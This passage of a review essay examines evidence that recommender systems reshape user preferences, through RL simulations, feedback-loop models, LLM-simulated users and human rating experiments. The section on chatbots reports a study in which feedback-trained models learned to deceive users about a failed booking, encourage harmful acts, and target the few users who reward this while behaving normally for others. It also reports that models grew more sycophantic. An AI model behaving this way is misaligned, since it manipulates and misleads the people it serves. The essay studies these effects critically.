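They then trained a myopic recommender, a long-horizon recommender with a discount factor of 0.99, and a version of each with a penalty for distance. The table shows the total value of users' choices, measured by three sets of tastes.

| Value measured by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
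|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users' preferences far from where they started and concentrating them in one region. The items users ended up picking had no value by their initial tastes. The myopic system moved preferences in the same direction, but less far.

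Carroll and colleagues summarize this by saying that the long-horizon policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one (6.33 versus 9.69). That percentage depends on weighting the three measures equally, and the long-horizon policy scored better on one of them, engagement.

The penalty works well by the measures used to define it, but it lowers engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% loss that leaves it below the plain myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that launches changes for gains of a fraction of a percent would not. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) also shows, in a related model, that penalizing harmful content may leave the best policy unchanged if the recommender ignores how preferences change.

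The forecast also overrated the policy it was meant to flag. The unpenalized long-horizon system scored 6.33 when measured by true tastes, but the learned network gave it 8.91. That estimate was still below the penalized system's, so the warning would have worked here, but with a smaller margin than it should have had.

### Users built to change

One objection to all three studies is that the researchers programmed the users to be changeable. Like Omar, who by stipulation acquires a taste for chess after three videos, these users change fast enough for the recommender to gain from it within ten steps or 30 posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction of their polarization rule from research by Christopher Bail and colleagues on exposure to opposing views, but that research doesn't say how much each post would multiply someone's click rate. The simulations therefore show what an optimizer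 would do with users like these, but not how changeable real people are.

The researchers chose these conditions deliberately. Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted an environment in which to test for tampering given the potential for polarization, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. The simulations therefore show what a recommender can do under such conditions, not how often real recommenders do it. That is still useful, because the results show that an algorithm can learn to polarize simulated users even when its objective doesn't mention polarization. The algorithm gave up clicks to do this, and dropped the strategy for the one user on whom it couldn't work.

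I think this reply answers the complaint that the results are circular, but it mostly doesn't address Freitas-Groff's doubt about whether a real system could find such a strategy amid noise. The simulations remove most of that difficulty. Kasirzadeh and Evans' agent chooses among three sources, and Carroll and colleagues' among six kinds of slate. Kasirzadeh and Evans also deliberately avoided deep Q-learning, the neural-network version that is more practical at industrial scale. Their simpler version provably converges on the best policy, whereas the deep version might have settled on a good, safe policy and missed the tampering one. That was a sensible choice for testing whether tampering increases reward, but it rules out the failure to find tampering that Freitas-Groff expects.

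Researchers can also program simulated users with the opposite assumption. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a simulator in which people leave sooner if consecutive lists repeat a category, so a long-horizon recommender has a reason to vary what it shows. Both assumptions are plausible, and the choice between them largely determines whether planning ahead looks dangerous or healthy. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) makes the general point that modelling choices critically shape simulation outcomes.

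### Language models as users

According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), researchers who model preference change have mostly either taken a rule from existing theory or learned one from data. The paper puts Carroll and colleagues in the second group, but their data came from simulated users who followed a rule taken from theory. Many simulations from 2025 and 2026 instead use a large language model to play the user, giving it a description of a person and a memory of what that person has seen.

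*SimUSER* (2025) comes closest to measuring preferences themselves. Its recommender offered 50 simulated viewers only action and horror films, and the viewers rated 500 randomly selected films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of browsing. Ratings for the two genres rose, particularly after 20 pages, and very different genres tended to get lower ratings. The method resembles the rating test suggested for Lena, and the result fits the known tendency of people to like things more after repeated exposure. But a language model whose memory contains only action and horror films may rate those genres highly because it is imitating a fan with that history. The paper calls for further validation.

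These simulated users may not have stable preferences. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that give each user tastes and a separate activity level, which determines how long the user browses. Raising the activity level made users interact with items that didn't suit them, yet their reported satisfaction still rose with the number of pages. If a setting for browsing time can alter what a simulated user appears to like, an apparent change in taste during a simulation could easily be an artefact.

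Comparisons with real people also cast doubt on using simulated users to study preference change. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots, and had GPT-4o play each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same order as the humans did, but they matched individual people's judgments far less well than those people matched their own. Their conversations and feedback also developed differently over several turns, and a simulation of preference change depends on getting that kind of development right.

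Some simulations do use human data, but not to check whether recommendations change people's preferences. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains its simulated users on large-scale engagement logs and tests how well they predict five kinds of engagement. The predictions improve as the history grows from 10 interactions to 150, but predicting what people will do next doesn't show whether the recommendations changed them. *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network* (2025) compares its predictions with a study of human participants, on outcomes such as how emotional a discussion is and how prominent group identity is in it. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) runs recommenders and simulated users in a closed loop and measures the diversity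 of what the users are shown rather than changes in what they prefer.

None of these checks calibrates the speed of preference change against data from people. To do that, researchers would have to assign people to recommenders at random, have them rate the same items repeatedly, and then build a simulated user whose ratings change by the same amount. Until someone does this, simulations with language models lack the same calibration as the three older studies. The problem is harder to notice with language models because a simulated user who chats about films looks more realistic than one made of three click probabilities.

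### The same result with chatbots

Experiments with simulated users have found similar behavior outside recommendation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up ratings. Within a few rounds, a model that had started with safety training was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and telling others that a failed booking had gone through. When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them and behaved normally with everyone else. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues defend their artificial ratings by arguing that the result matters even if only a small minority of users behave this way. Much of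 the time, the chatbots learned to tell people what they already wanted to hear, which doesn't require changing their preferences. In one setting, users who were unsure about trying smoking, for example, became more likely to do it, but Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, have since extended this work to language models that compete for audiences. There is also some evidence from real people's ratings. Kirk and colleagues found that training on them made chatbots more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

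## Can tastes narrow when nothing is trying to change them?

A recommender can narrow what people watch, and perhaps what they like, without gaining anything from the change. The long-horizon agents in the simulations above gave up early clicks to get more later, and that early loss made their influence visible. A myopic recommender makes no such trade, but it may still change a user's tastes, depending on how watching something affects how much she likes it. Some modellers assume that watching has no effect on liking, others that it increases liking, and others that it eventually decreases it.

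### Choices converge while tastes stay fixed

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulate a service with 100 users whose tastes never change. The service adds ten new items every round. Each item has a fixed utility for each user, between 0 and 1, and users know, on average, about 98% of that utility before they choose. In each round, a user picks one item she hasn't had before. The program multiplies each item's known utility by *n*^−0.8, where *n* is the item's place in her list, and she takes the item with the highest product. The tenth item's known utility therefore has to be more than six times the first item's for her to prefer it.

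Her picks reflect the list as well as her taste, but a model trained on them attributes them to taste alone. Chaney and colleagues call this algorithmic confounding. They tested four standard methods:

- popularity, which gives everyone the same list
- content filtering, which matches an item's attributes to a user's
- social filtering, which relies on what a user's contacts picked
- matrix factorization, which infers hidden tastes from the pattern of who picked what

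They compared these with a random order and with an ideal recommender that ranks items by their true utility. In one version of the experiment, the methods trained once, after 50 rounds of random new items. In the other, the methods trained after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the next 90.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number either had picked. Two users with ten picks each and five in common would score 5/15, or 0.33. People with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, so the researchers compared the overlap with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

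When the recommender was trained only once, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, their overlap kept rising above the ideal under all four methods, with no matching gain in utility. When users were compared in random pairs, recommending by popularity made them most alike and content filtering least, though still more alike than the ideal. Users who lost the most utility relative to the ideal also tended to have converged most on their nearest neighbour, so an average over all users would hide which ones lose utility as tastes converge.

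This homogenization is between people and affects only what they consume. If the service switched to the ideal recommender, the same users would start choosing what suits them again. The loss of utility may also be avoidable. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data to correct for the confounding could both raise utility and make users less alike.

### Interests that reinforce themselves

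In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), five DeepMind researchers let interests change. They write a user's interest in item *a* at time *t* as μₜ(*a*), which is positive if she is interested and negative if she isn't. The feedback loop is "weakly degenerate" if her interests are certain to travel arbitrarily far from where they began, even if they sometimes come back:

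lim sup ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = ∞.

It is "strongly degenerate" if they also stay away, so that the distance itself tends to infinity.

For weak degeneracy, it is enough that interest in an item the service keeps showing always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below that level. Strong degeneracy also requires that each change is limited in size and that, on average, very high interest rises and very low interest falls by at least some fixed amount.

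In the simulation, a user clicks on an item with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is her interest in it. A click adds a small amount δ to her interest, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. If δ is 0.01 and μ is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27) = 0.0046 on average. At μ = −1, each showing lowers it by the same amount. A mild initial leaning therefore grows until, at μ = 5, she clicks more than 99% of the time.

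The recommender showed this user five items per round from a pool of 100, for 5,000 rounds. One version, the "oracle", was a perfect myopic recommender that always showed the five items she was currently most interested in. Its recommendations and her strongest interests soon narrowed to the same few items. Two bandit algorithms, which keep trying other items, had the same effect more slowly. Random recommendations also moved her interests, but much more slowly still. Her interests changed fastest under a version that always chose the items with the largest δ, which also maximized her clicks in the long run. So matching current interests well is enough to cause the narrowing, and planning ahead speeds it up.

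The size of the pool matters because a service with a fixed pool must eventually show some items repeatedly. Jiang and colleagues argue that guaranteeing against degeneration requires the pool to grow at least in proportion to time. In the simulation, growth in proportion to the square root of time was enough to prevent degeneration for random recommendations and for the bandit algorithm that tries every new item at least once. The other bandit needed growth in proportion to time. The oracle kept narrowing the user's interests at every rate they tried, since new items don't help if the recommender keeps showing the old favourites.

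YouTube's pool of videos grows, but this is limited reassurance that tastes won't narrow, because an "item" in the model can also be a category, and a thousand new chess videos don't add a new category.

### An item that pulls taste towards it

A different rule, in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022), makes the pull of an item depend on how well it already suits the user. Both her taste *p* and the item *q* are lists of numbers with length 1, in the geometric sense that their squares add up to 1. Her rating of the item is the product *p*ᵀ*q*, which is 1 for a perfect match. After she consumes it, her taste becomes

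*p* + η(*p*ᵀ*q*)*q*, rescaled to length 1,

where the step size η sets how impressionable she is. An item she likes pulls her taste towards it, and an item she dislikes pushes her taste away. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

Nadia's taste is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is for crime dramas and the second for nature films. A service shows her a pure crime drama, (1, 0), and η is 0.5. Her rating is 0.8, so the update adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the first number and gives (1.2, 0.6). Rescaling turns this into (0.89, 0.45). A second crime drama moves her taste to (0.95, 0.32), and after ten her taste for nature films is down to about 0.01.

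The service would have succeeded even with a poor first guess. If Nadia had started at (0.1, 0.995), barely interested in crime, six crime dramas in a row would have made her prefer them to nature films. Dean and Morgenstern prove that if a service keeps showing any one item that the user likes at all, the total shortfall from perfect ratings never exceeds a fixed bound, however long the user stays. For Nadia's actual starting taste, the total is only about 0.4. They conclude that maximizing ratings is an almost trivial goal in this model. Excellent ratings also don't show that a service found what someone already liked, since she may have come to like what it recommended.

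In earlier work with the same rule, everyone saw the same content, and the population split into two opposed camps. Personalized recommendations can instead produce what Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". Each person's taste narrows towards a nearby item, so people who began with similar tastes end up with identical ones. People near different items stay apart, so the population as a whole neither converges nor polarizes.

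Showing Nadia only the closest available match will still shift her taste unless the match is perfect. Suppose the service has the crime drama and a film about wildlife poaching, (0.6, 0.8). She rates the poaching film higher, at 0.96 against 0.8, but if the service shows her nothing else, her taste will end up at (0.6, 0.8). Dean and Morgenstern's solution is to choose at random from a weighted mix. For Nadia, showing the crime drama 36% of the time and the poaching film 64% of the time makes the two pulls cancel on average. Their guarantee also requires that she becomes less impressionable over time, that the catalogue is varied enough, and that the service knows her initial taste or can work it out from her reactions.

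### When repetition bores

Boredom can reverse the result. Suppose watching something she likes makes Nadia want less of it, so η is −0.5 instead of 0.5. The service has one crime drama, (1, 0), and one nature film, (0, 1), and always shows whichever currently suits her better.

| Round | Liking grows (η = 0.5) | Liking fades (η = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.80, 0.60) | (0.80, 0.60) |
| 1 | crime → (0.89, 0.45) | crime → (0.55, 0.83) |
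| 2 | crime → (0.95, 0.32) | nature → (0.80, 0.60) |
| 3 | crime → (0.98, 0.22) | crime → (0.55, 0.83) |
| 4 | crime → (0.99, 0.15) | nature → (0.80, 0.60) |

Both columns use the same recommender and differ only in what they assume about Nadia's psychology. In one, she becomes a crime fan who has almost lost interest in nature films, and in the other she alternates between the two forever. The example is slightly too favorable to the service, because rescaling always turns boredom with one subject into appetite for the other, whereas a real viewer might get tired of both and cancel.

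Jiang and colleagues' simulation contains the same reversal, though they don't mention it. They drew each item's δ at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest. Under their formula, interest in those items drifts back towards zero, and strong degeneracy holds only for the other half.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues argue that modellers should take such assumptions from psychology and then check what they predict. They cite experiments in which liking grew with exposure and others in which it faded, and turn three well-known effects into rules for updating preferences.

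**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like what is familiar. At each step the user's taste π moves a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the item *v* she was shown:

π + γ(*v* − π).

Under mere exposure, a service could get Nadia to like something she dislikes by showing it to her repeatedly, because the effect doesn't depend on her opinion of the item. Under Dean and Morgenstern's rule, the repetition would make her dislike it more. With mere exposure, a recommender that always shows the best match soon settles on one item, and the user's taste moves to it. If the recommender sometimes shows other things, the user's taste keeps moving around the catalogue.

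Under **operant conditioning**, taste depends on surprise. A user's taste shifts towards an item that is better than she expected based on her recent ratings, and away from one that disappoints her. This creates a cycle of enthusiasm and boredom. A good recommendation raises her liking, so the service repeats it, and her expectations rise. A slightly worse experience then disappoints her. The service keeps recommending the item because it is still her best match, and her ratings fall until she has almost no preference left. Once her expectations are low enough, something else can pleasantly surprise her.

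**Hedonic adaptation** returns a user's tastes to a fixed baseline, whatever she sees. If this were the only effect, no recommender could change anyone's tastes for long. When combined with mere exposure, it limits how far tastes change.

Curmei and colleagues haven't tested these rules on platform data, and say they know of no psychological evidence for the swings their conditioning rule produces. They also consider it unlikely that real people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. This counts against any model in which the pull never weakens, including the growing column of Nadia's table.

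Tastes can also shift without narrowing. Curmei and colleagues built a recommender that keeps pushing a user's taste in the direction it was already going. Under mere exposure, it got higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard recommender that balances ratings against variety. Judged only on those two measures, it would look like an improvement, but it got its variety by changing what the user liked. Varied consumption therefore doesn't prove that a service has left a user's taste unchanged.

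### Accurate and boring

Boredom doesn't guarantee variety. Nadia's service switched to nature films because it immediately detected the change in her taste and she already liked the alternative. Samsun Knight, who studies marketing and machine learning at the University of Toronto, modelled what happens without those advantages. His article *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarizes the work, which appeared in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In his model, people need several encounters with a new style to appreciate it, but their enjoyment eventually falls if they hear too much of it.

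A recommender can go wrong in two ways. It may model how familiarity affects taste but optimize only a few weeks or months ahead, while tastes take years to form. It will then drop an unfamiliar style before listeners have learned to like it. Or it may treat engagement as a measure of fixed quality, without accounting for how its own past recommendations made the listener keen on a style or tired of it.

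The second mistake can persist because the service's predictions keep matching what it observes. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of a great song would be 0.9 if she hadn't heard it lately, but constant play has lowered it to 0.5. Her enjoyment of a mediocre song is also 0.5. The service alternates between the two, predicts 0.5 each time, and is always right. It would discover its error only if it stopped playing the great song for a while. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that switching between an overplayed good item and a poor one is called "straddling" in the model, and that this kind of recommender eventually stops exploring.

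Here the listener's experience narrows, but she doesn't grow fonder of what she hears. She likes her favourites less than she would after a break, and she never acquires other tastes that she would have developed with a more adventurous service. The absence of those tastes is a difference in her preferences that the service caused, although her listening history would not show it.

Knight's main illustration is hip-hop. He imagines a recommender in 1978 testing early tracks on fans of disco and funk, finding that few of them engage, and dropping the genre for good. Human gatekeepers made much the same mistake. By Knight's own account, black radio kept hip-hop at a distance for years, and the genre took two decades to become the best-selling music in America. It survived because people could hear it elsewhere, such as at parties. The argument depends on how much of a listener's music comes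 through the recommender and on how the recommender chooses. The evidence is also entirely theoretical. According to Dolan, Knight checked his proofs with a thousand simulated trials and no human participants.

### Does randomness help?

In Knight's model, listeners are better off when recommendations are somewhat inaccurate. Errors give listeners a break from overplayed favourites and give unfamiliar music the repeated hearings it needs. Too many errors make the recommendations useless, so listeners' welfare is highest at a moderate level of noise. Knight advises platforms to judge recommendations over longer periods and to explore more than a single A/B test would justify.

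Jiang and colleagues also recommend continual exploration, but a small amount can backfire. In their simulation, adding a little noise to the oracle made interests become extreme faster. The original top five were not the most self-reinforcing items, and the noise gave those items a chance to be recommended. Beyond that point, more noise slowed the process.

Random recommendations can even make people's tastes more alike. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* studies a bandit algorithm that assumes tastes are fixed, although its users' tastes move towards whatever it shows them, by smaller and smaller amounts. A parameter *a* sets how strongly the algorithm favours items it predicts a user will like. At *a* = 0 it shows every item equally often, and every user's taste ends up at the average of the catalogue, wherever it started. When *a* is large, each user's taste settles on a single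 item, and which item depends partly on the user's starting taste. The switch between these outcomes can be abrupt. In an example with three items, users with three different starting tastes all converged on one point at *a* = 7 but ended up at different points at *a* = 8.

In this model, strong personalization narrows each person's taste but preserves some differences between people. Random recommendations keep each person's taste broad but erase the differences between people, so whether randomness helps depends on whether one wants to protect variety within each person's taste or across people.

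The bandit algorithm can also make one user's taste match another's. In a simulation with three users, two had similar profiles, but one of those two made only 2% of the visits. The algorithm had too little data to distinguish her from the similar user who visited often, so it gave her similar recommendations, and her taste came to match that user's. When the two visited equally often, the algorithm learned to distinguish them and their tastes diverged. This resembles what happened to poorly served users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, except that here the mistaken recommendations change the user's taste until they suit her.

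A model of one listener's boredom doesn't show how diverse a whole market will be. If every subscriber alternated between the same two films, as Nadia does in the second column of her table, each person's viewing would be fairly varied but identical to everyone else's. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) examines why some national music markets sustain a rich diversity while others converge on mostly formulaic output, considering institutions and social priors alongside algorithms. The other models here leave out a country's radio stations, music schools and record labels, any of which could expose listeners to music that an accurate recommender would never play them.

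## Do recommendations change what individual people like?

Modellers have to assume how watching something affects how much Nadia likes it, but experiments on people can test those assumptions. In a few experiments, researchers ask people directly how much they like something or expect to like it.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

Some services display a prediction of how many stars a user will give an item. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues tested whether these predictions affect users' opinions by asking people to re-rate films they had already rated. When no prediction was shown, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers showed a false prediction one point above or below a person's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move in the direction of the prediction.

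These people had seen the films before the experiment, so they were rating them partly from memory. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2011) reports three laboratory studies in which people rated something they had just seen or read. All three used a scale of 1 to 5 stars, with half-stars allowed.

In one study, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told some of them that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 stars, told others 4.5 stars, and told a control group nothing. The researchers made up both numbers. Viewers who saw the high number before watching gave the episode 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low number gave it 2.78. The control group gave it 3.22.

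Another study used a real recommender to predict how 197 people would rate television shows they hadn't seen. Each person watched an episode of a show with a predicted rating between 2.5 and 3.5 stars. The researchers showed each person the true prediction, a prediction raised by 1.5 stars, a prediction lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. People who saw the inflated prediction rated the show 0.40 stars above the true prediction on average, and people who saw the deflated one rated it 0.12 stars below. Seeing the true prediction made no difference compared with seeing none.

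The last study tested several smaller distortions on each person. Each of 61 people rated 50 jokes to give the recommender data, then rated 40 more with predictions displayed. Ten of those predictions were genuine, and the other 30 had been shifted up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. Ratings moved in the direction of the distortion by about 0.35 stars per star, with no sign of a threshold. The correlation between distortion and rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people, so some people ignored the predictions or went slightly against them.

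| What people rated | Participants | Change in rating per star of distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One sitcom episode, invented predictions | 206 | 0.23 |
| A recommended show, altered predictions | 197 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, altered predictions | 61 | 0.35 |

For the two television studies, the last column shows the difference between the high and low groups divided by three, the number of stars between their predictions.

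### Did they enjoy it more?

A viewer who sees an inflated prediction and gives a higher rating may have enjoyed the episode more. She may also have enjoyed it no more than she otherwise would have, but chosen a higher number anyway or decided that it must be better than it seemed to her.

The timing of the prediction helps to distinguish these explanations. Some of the sitcom viewers saw the invented number only after the episode had ended, when it could no longer affect how much they enjoyed watching. Among these viewers, those shown a high number still rated the episode 0.55 stars higher on average than those shown a low one. The gap was 0.70 stars among people who saw the number beforehand, and the researchers found no significant effect of timing. They concluded that the number probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. Psychologists call this anchoring, where people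 start from a number they have just seen and don't adjust far enough away from it.

In later experiments, reported in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, though no design removed the effect. They traced part of the distortion to the match between the scale of the prediction and the scale on which people answered. That part looks like a change in the ratings people reported rather than in how much they liked the shows, since a real change in liking wouldn't depend on whether they answered in the same units as the prediction.

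Some of the remainder may be a changed belief about quality. In one version of the sitcom study, the researchers described the recommender as an early prototype and its prediction as tentative. The gap between the high and low groups shrank to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), the journal article that followed, cites this sensitivity to reliability as evidence that the effect isn't purely numerical. If people give less weight to a source they trust less, they are treating the prediction as evidence. But the sitcom data support this only weakly. The two gaps differ by 0.45 stars, only about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference, so chance could easily explain it.

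None of this shows a changed preference, because the predictions gave the groups different information and they rated the episode immediately. A better test would be to bring the sitcom viewers back a month later, show them no prediction, and ask them to rate the episode again or choose between another episode and a different show. If the group shown the high prediction still liked the sitcom more, the prediction would have changed more than their initial rating.

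Even if predicted ratings change only what people report, not what they like, they can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a service predicts 4.5 stars for a show that a viewer would otherwise give 3. At the rate in the joke study, seeing the prediction raises her rating to about 3.5. The service's measured error falls by about a third, from 1.5 stars to 1, although her taste is the same and the prediction was bad. The service then trains its next model on her inflated rating. This is a small version of the loop that worries Russell, but it doesn't require any change in what people like.

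### Learning that a film is worth watching

A recommendation can also change what people choose, by making them aware of an item or persuading them that they will like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films but doesn't host them. Their main analysis covers 1,006 users over about six months in 2021.

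For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with nearly equal predictions. They then randomly assigned one film from each group to each of these conditions:

- **Control:** the site neither recommended the film nor asked about it.
- **Exposure only:** the film could appear in a survey that showed its title and poster and asked how the user expected to rate it, and how sure they were.
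- **Recommendation:** the film could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks" on the home page, with its predicted rating.

Because the films in each group had similar predictions, differences in how often people watched them should come from the treatment. The table shows the percentage of films watched, counting only groups where the site had surveyed or recommended at least one film.

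| How the researchers counted viewings | Control | Exposure only | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: reported viewing date, or a new rating for a film previously marked unwatched | 1.2% | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Loose: any new rating on the site | 1.2% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

By the strict count, which the researchers prefer, awareness adds 0.2 percentage points and recommendation a further 1.8. By the loose count, the two are almost equal, at 1.1 and 1.3 points, but that count may include films people saw years ago, because the survey asked them to rate any listed film they had already seen. Recommendation adds to the effect of awareness by either count, but how much more it matters than awareness depends heavily on which count is used.

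In a newer version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information influences users more than awareness does, particularly less experienced users. The 2022 data support part of that account. An extra star in the rating users expected to give a film raised their chance of watching it by about 1 percentage point, while moving from the lowest to the highest level of uncertainty about the film lowered it by about 3.

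The direct evidence that recommendations changed those beliefs is weaker. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure people were or on how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. An effect appeared only for films people had been unsure about. At the highest level of uncertainty, a recommendation brought the expected rating an estimated 0.05 stars closer to the prediction. The researchers point out that their test understates the effect, because people who are fully persuaded by a recommendation watch the film and drop out of the comparison. Participation was also selective. The researchers approached 4,572 users, of whom 1,033 completed at least one survey, and *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* lists selection bias in responses among the difficulties of collecting such data.

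The recommended films also had the advantage of appearing on the home page, where users could click through to the trailer and synopsis, which they couldn't do in the survey. Recommendation raised the chance of visiting a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, while exposure alone didn't raise it. Some of the extra viewing may therefore come from prominence and convenience rather than from users being told they would like the film, and none of these requires a change in taste.

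Recommendations can make a person's viewing history look as if their taste has changed when it hasn't. Tomás, a hypothetical MovieLens user, has never watched a Korean thriller because he doesn't know whether he would like one. The site recommends one, and he gives it 4.5 stars, the same rating he would have given it two years earlier. He is now much surer that he would like similar films, so he watches eight more. Any model that infers taste from choices will register a new preference. Aridor and colleagues found some evidence that watching a film makes people less uncertain about similar ones, but only seeing a recommendation had no such effect.

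The experiment shows that a recommender can considerably change what people watch even if their enjoyment of each film stays the same. It can't show whether Tomás's taste also changed, because its model treats each person's enjoyment of each film as fixed and the researchers didn't ask people to re-rate the same films as their viewing changed.

### Liking what is familiar

The mere-exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed, is different because people come to like something more just from encountering it repeatedly, even if they learn nothing useful about it. In a typical experiment, researchers show people unfamiliar shapes or play them unfamiliar tunes, some more often than others, and then ask how much they like each one. If Lena rates a jazz track higher after hearing it ten times, and has learned nothing about it except how it goes, then by the rating test her preference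 has shifted.

Another psychologist, Daniel Berlyne, proposed that liking rises with familiarity and then falls, much as Knight's model assumes. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, note that some studies support Berlyne's claims and others contradict them, although researchers widely accept that familiarity matters for musical taste. They cite an analysis of the streaming service Deezer that fits his theory for newly discovered songs. But streaming records show how often people play a song, and someone may stop playing a song she still loves because she wants a change.

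### A month of electronic music

Porcaro and colleagues also tested whether repeated recommendations can make people more open to an unfamiliar genre. They recruited 110 Spotify users aged 18 to 42 in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music. For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded what participants normally listened to. For the next four, participants heard a new three-minute mix every weekday, 20 in all. They heard no mixes in the final four weeks, so that the researchers could see whether any effects lasted.

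Half the participants heard mixes from 20 genres of electronic music, such as ambient, techno and jungle. The other half heard only trance, a fast and danceable genre close to the popular stereotype of the music. After dropouts, the analysis covered 45 people in the varied group and 49 in the trance group.

The main measure of taste was openness, on a scale from 0 to 5. Participants said whether they would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once every two weeks, once a week, twice a week or every day, and scored a point for each yes. The researchers also timed participants as they sorted genre names alongside pleasant and unpleasant words, to test for associations people may not be aware of. Participants answered a questionnaire on stereotypes about the music and rated how much they liked each mix after hearing it.

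Openness rose slightly. Between the start and end of the study, the share of people scoring 3 or more rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. Across both groups, the increase immediately after the month of listening had a p-value of 0.10, the lenient threshold the researchers had chosen for an exploratory study. A month later, the p-value was 0.16. But unconscious associations fell from slightly positive to almost neutral.

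Variety made no detectable difference to openness. The estimated difference between the groups' changes was 0.1 points in favour of variety, with a standard error of 0.27, so the data are compatible with anything from about 0.4 points in favour of trance to 0.6 in favour of variety. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a smaller one. Openness also had little room to increase, because the median participant was already willing to listen twice a week at the start.

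Variety did make people more curious. After each mix, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks, though they weren't paid extra for doing so. In the median session, 15 people in the varied group opened it, compared with 9 in the trance group. Some people in the varied group opened playlists even after the mixes that the group liked least. A streaming service would have been wrong to count those visits as a sign of taste.

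Varied listening also changed what people thought electronic music was. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that it mostly used acoustic instruments, and by the end only about half did. Both groups came to see the genre as more diverse, especially the varied group. This makes the openness scores harder to interpret, because someone who pictures nightclub music in May and ambient music in July may become more willing to listen to an hour of "electronic music" without liking any particular track more. Each session used a new mix, so the ratings don't measure whether people grew fonder of the same music. Mixes that sounded more familiar got higher ratings, with correlations of 0.55 in the varied group and 0.72 in the trance group, but people may find conventional music both familiar and pleasant on first hearing.

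The study also lacked a control group that heard no electronic music, so people's answers could have changed because they answered the same questions six times or because summer arrived, rather than because of the mixes. In a survey at the end, participants remembered having been less open and less appreciative before the study, but after a month of paid listening sessions, they may have overestimated how much the sessions changed them. The researchers also asked everyone to listen attentively in a quiet place, whereas people often play recommended music in the background.

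Porcaro and colleagues infer that openness depends strongly on exposure and fades quickly when exposure stops, but their data don't clearly establish either that the music made people more open or that the effect wore off. The sample was small, and there was no unexposed group. The median score was 4 at the start, after the listening sessions and a month later, and an increase with a p-value of 0.10 may be nearly the same size as one with a p-value of 0.16.

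## Do habits last after personalized recommendations are removed?

Suppose Lena's streaming service stops putting jazz in her playlist. If jazz falls from 30% of what she plays back to its earlier share within a few weeks, the playlist probably changed what she heard but not what she liked. If she keeps playing it, her taste may have changed. Companies can run this test on huge numbers of people because it requires only records of what they play.

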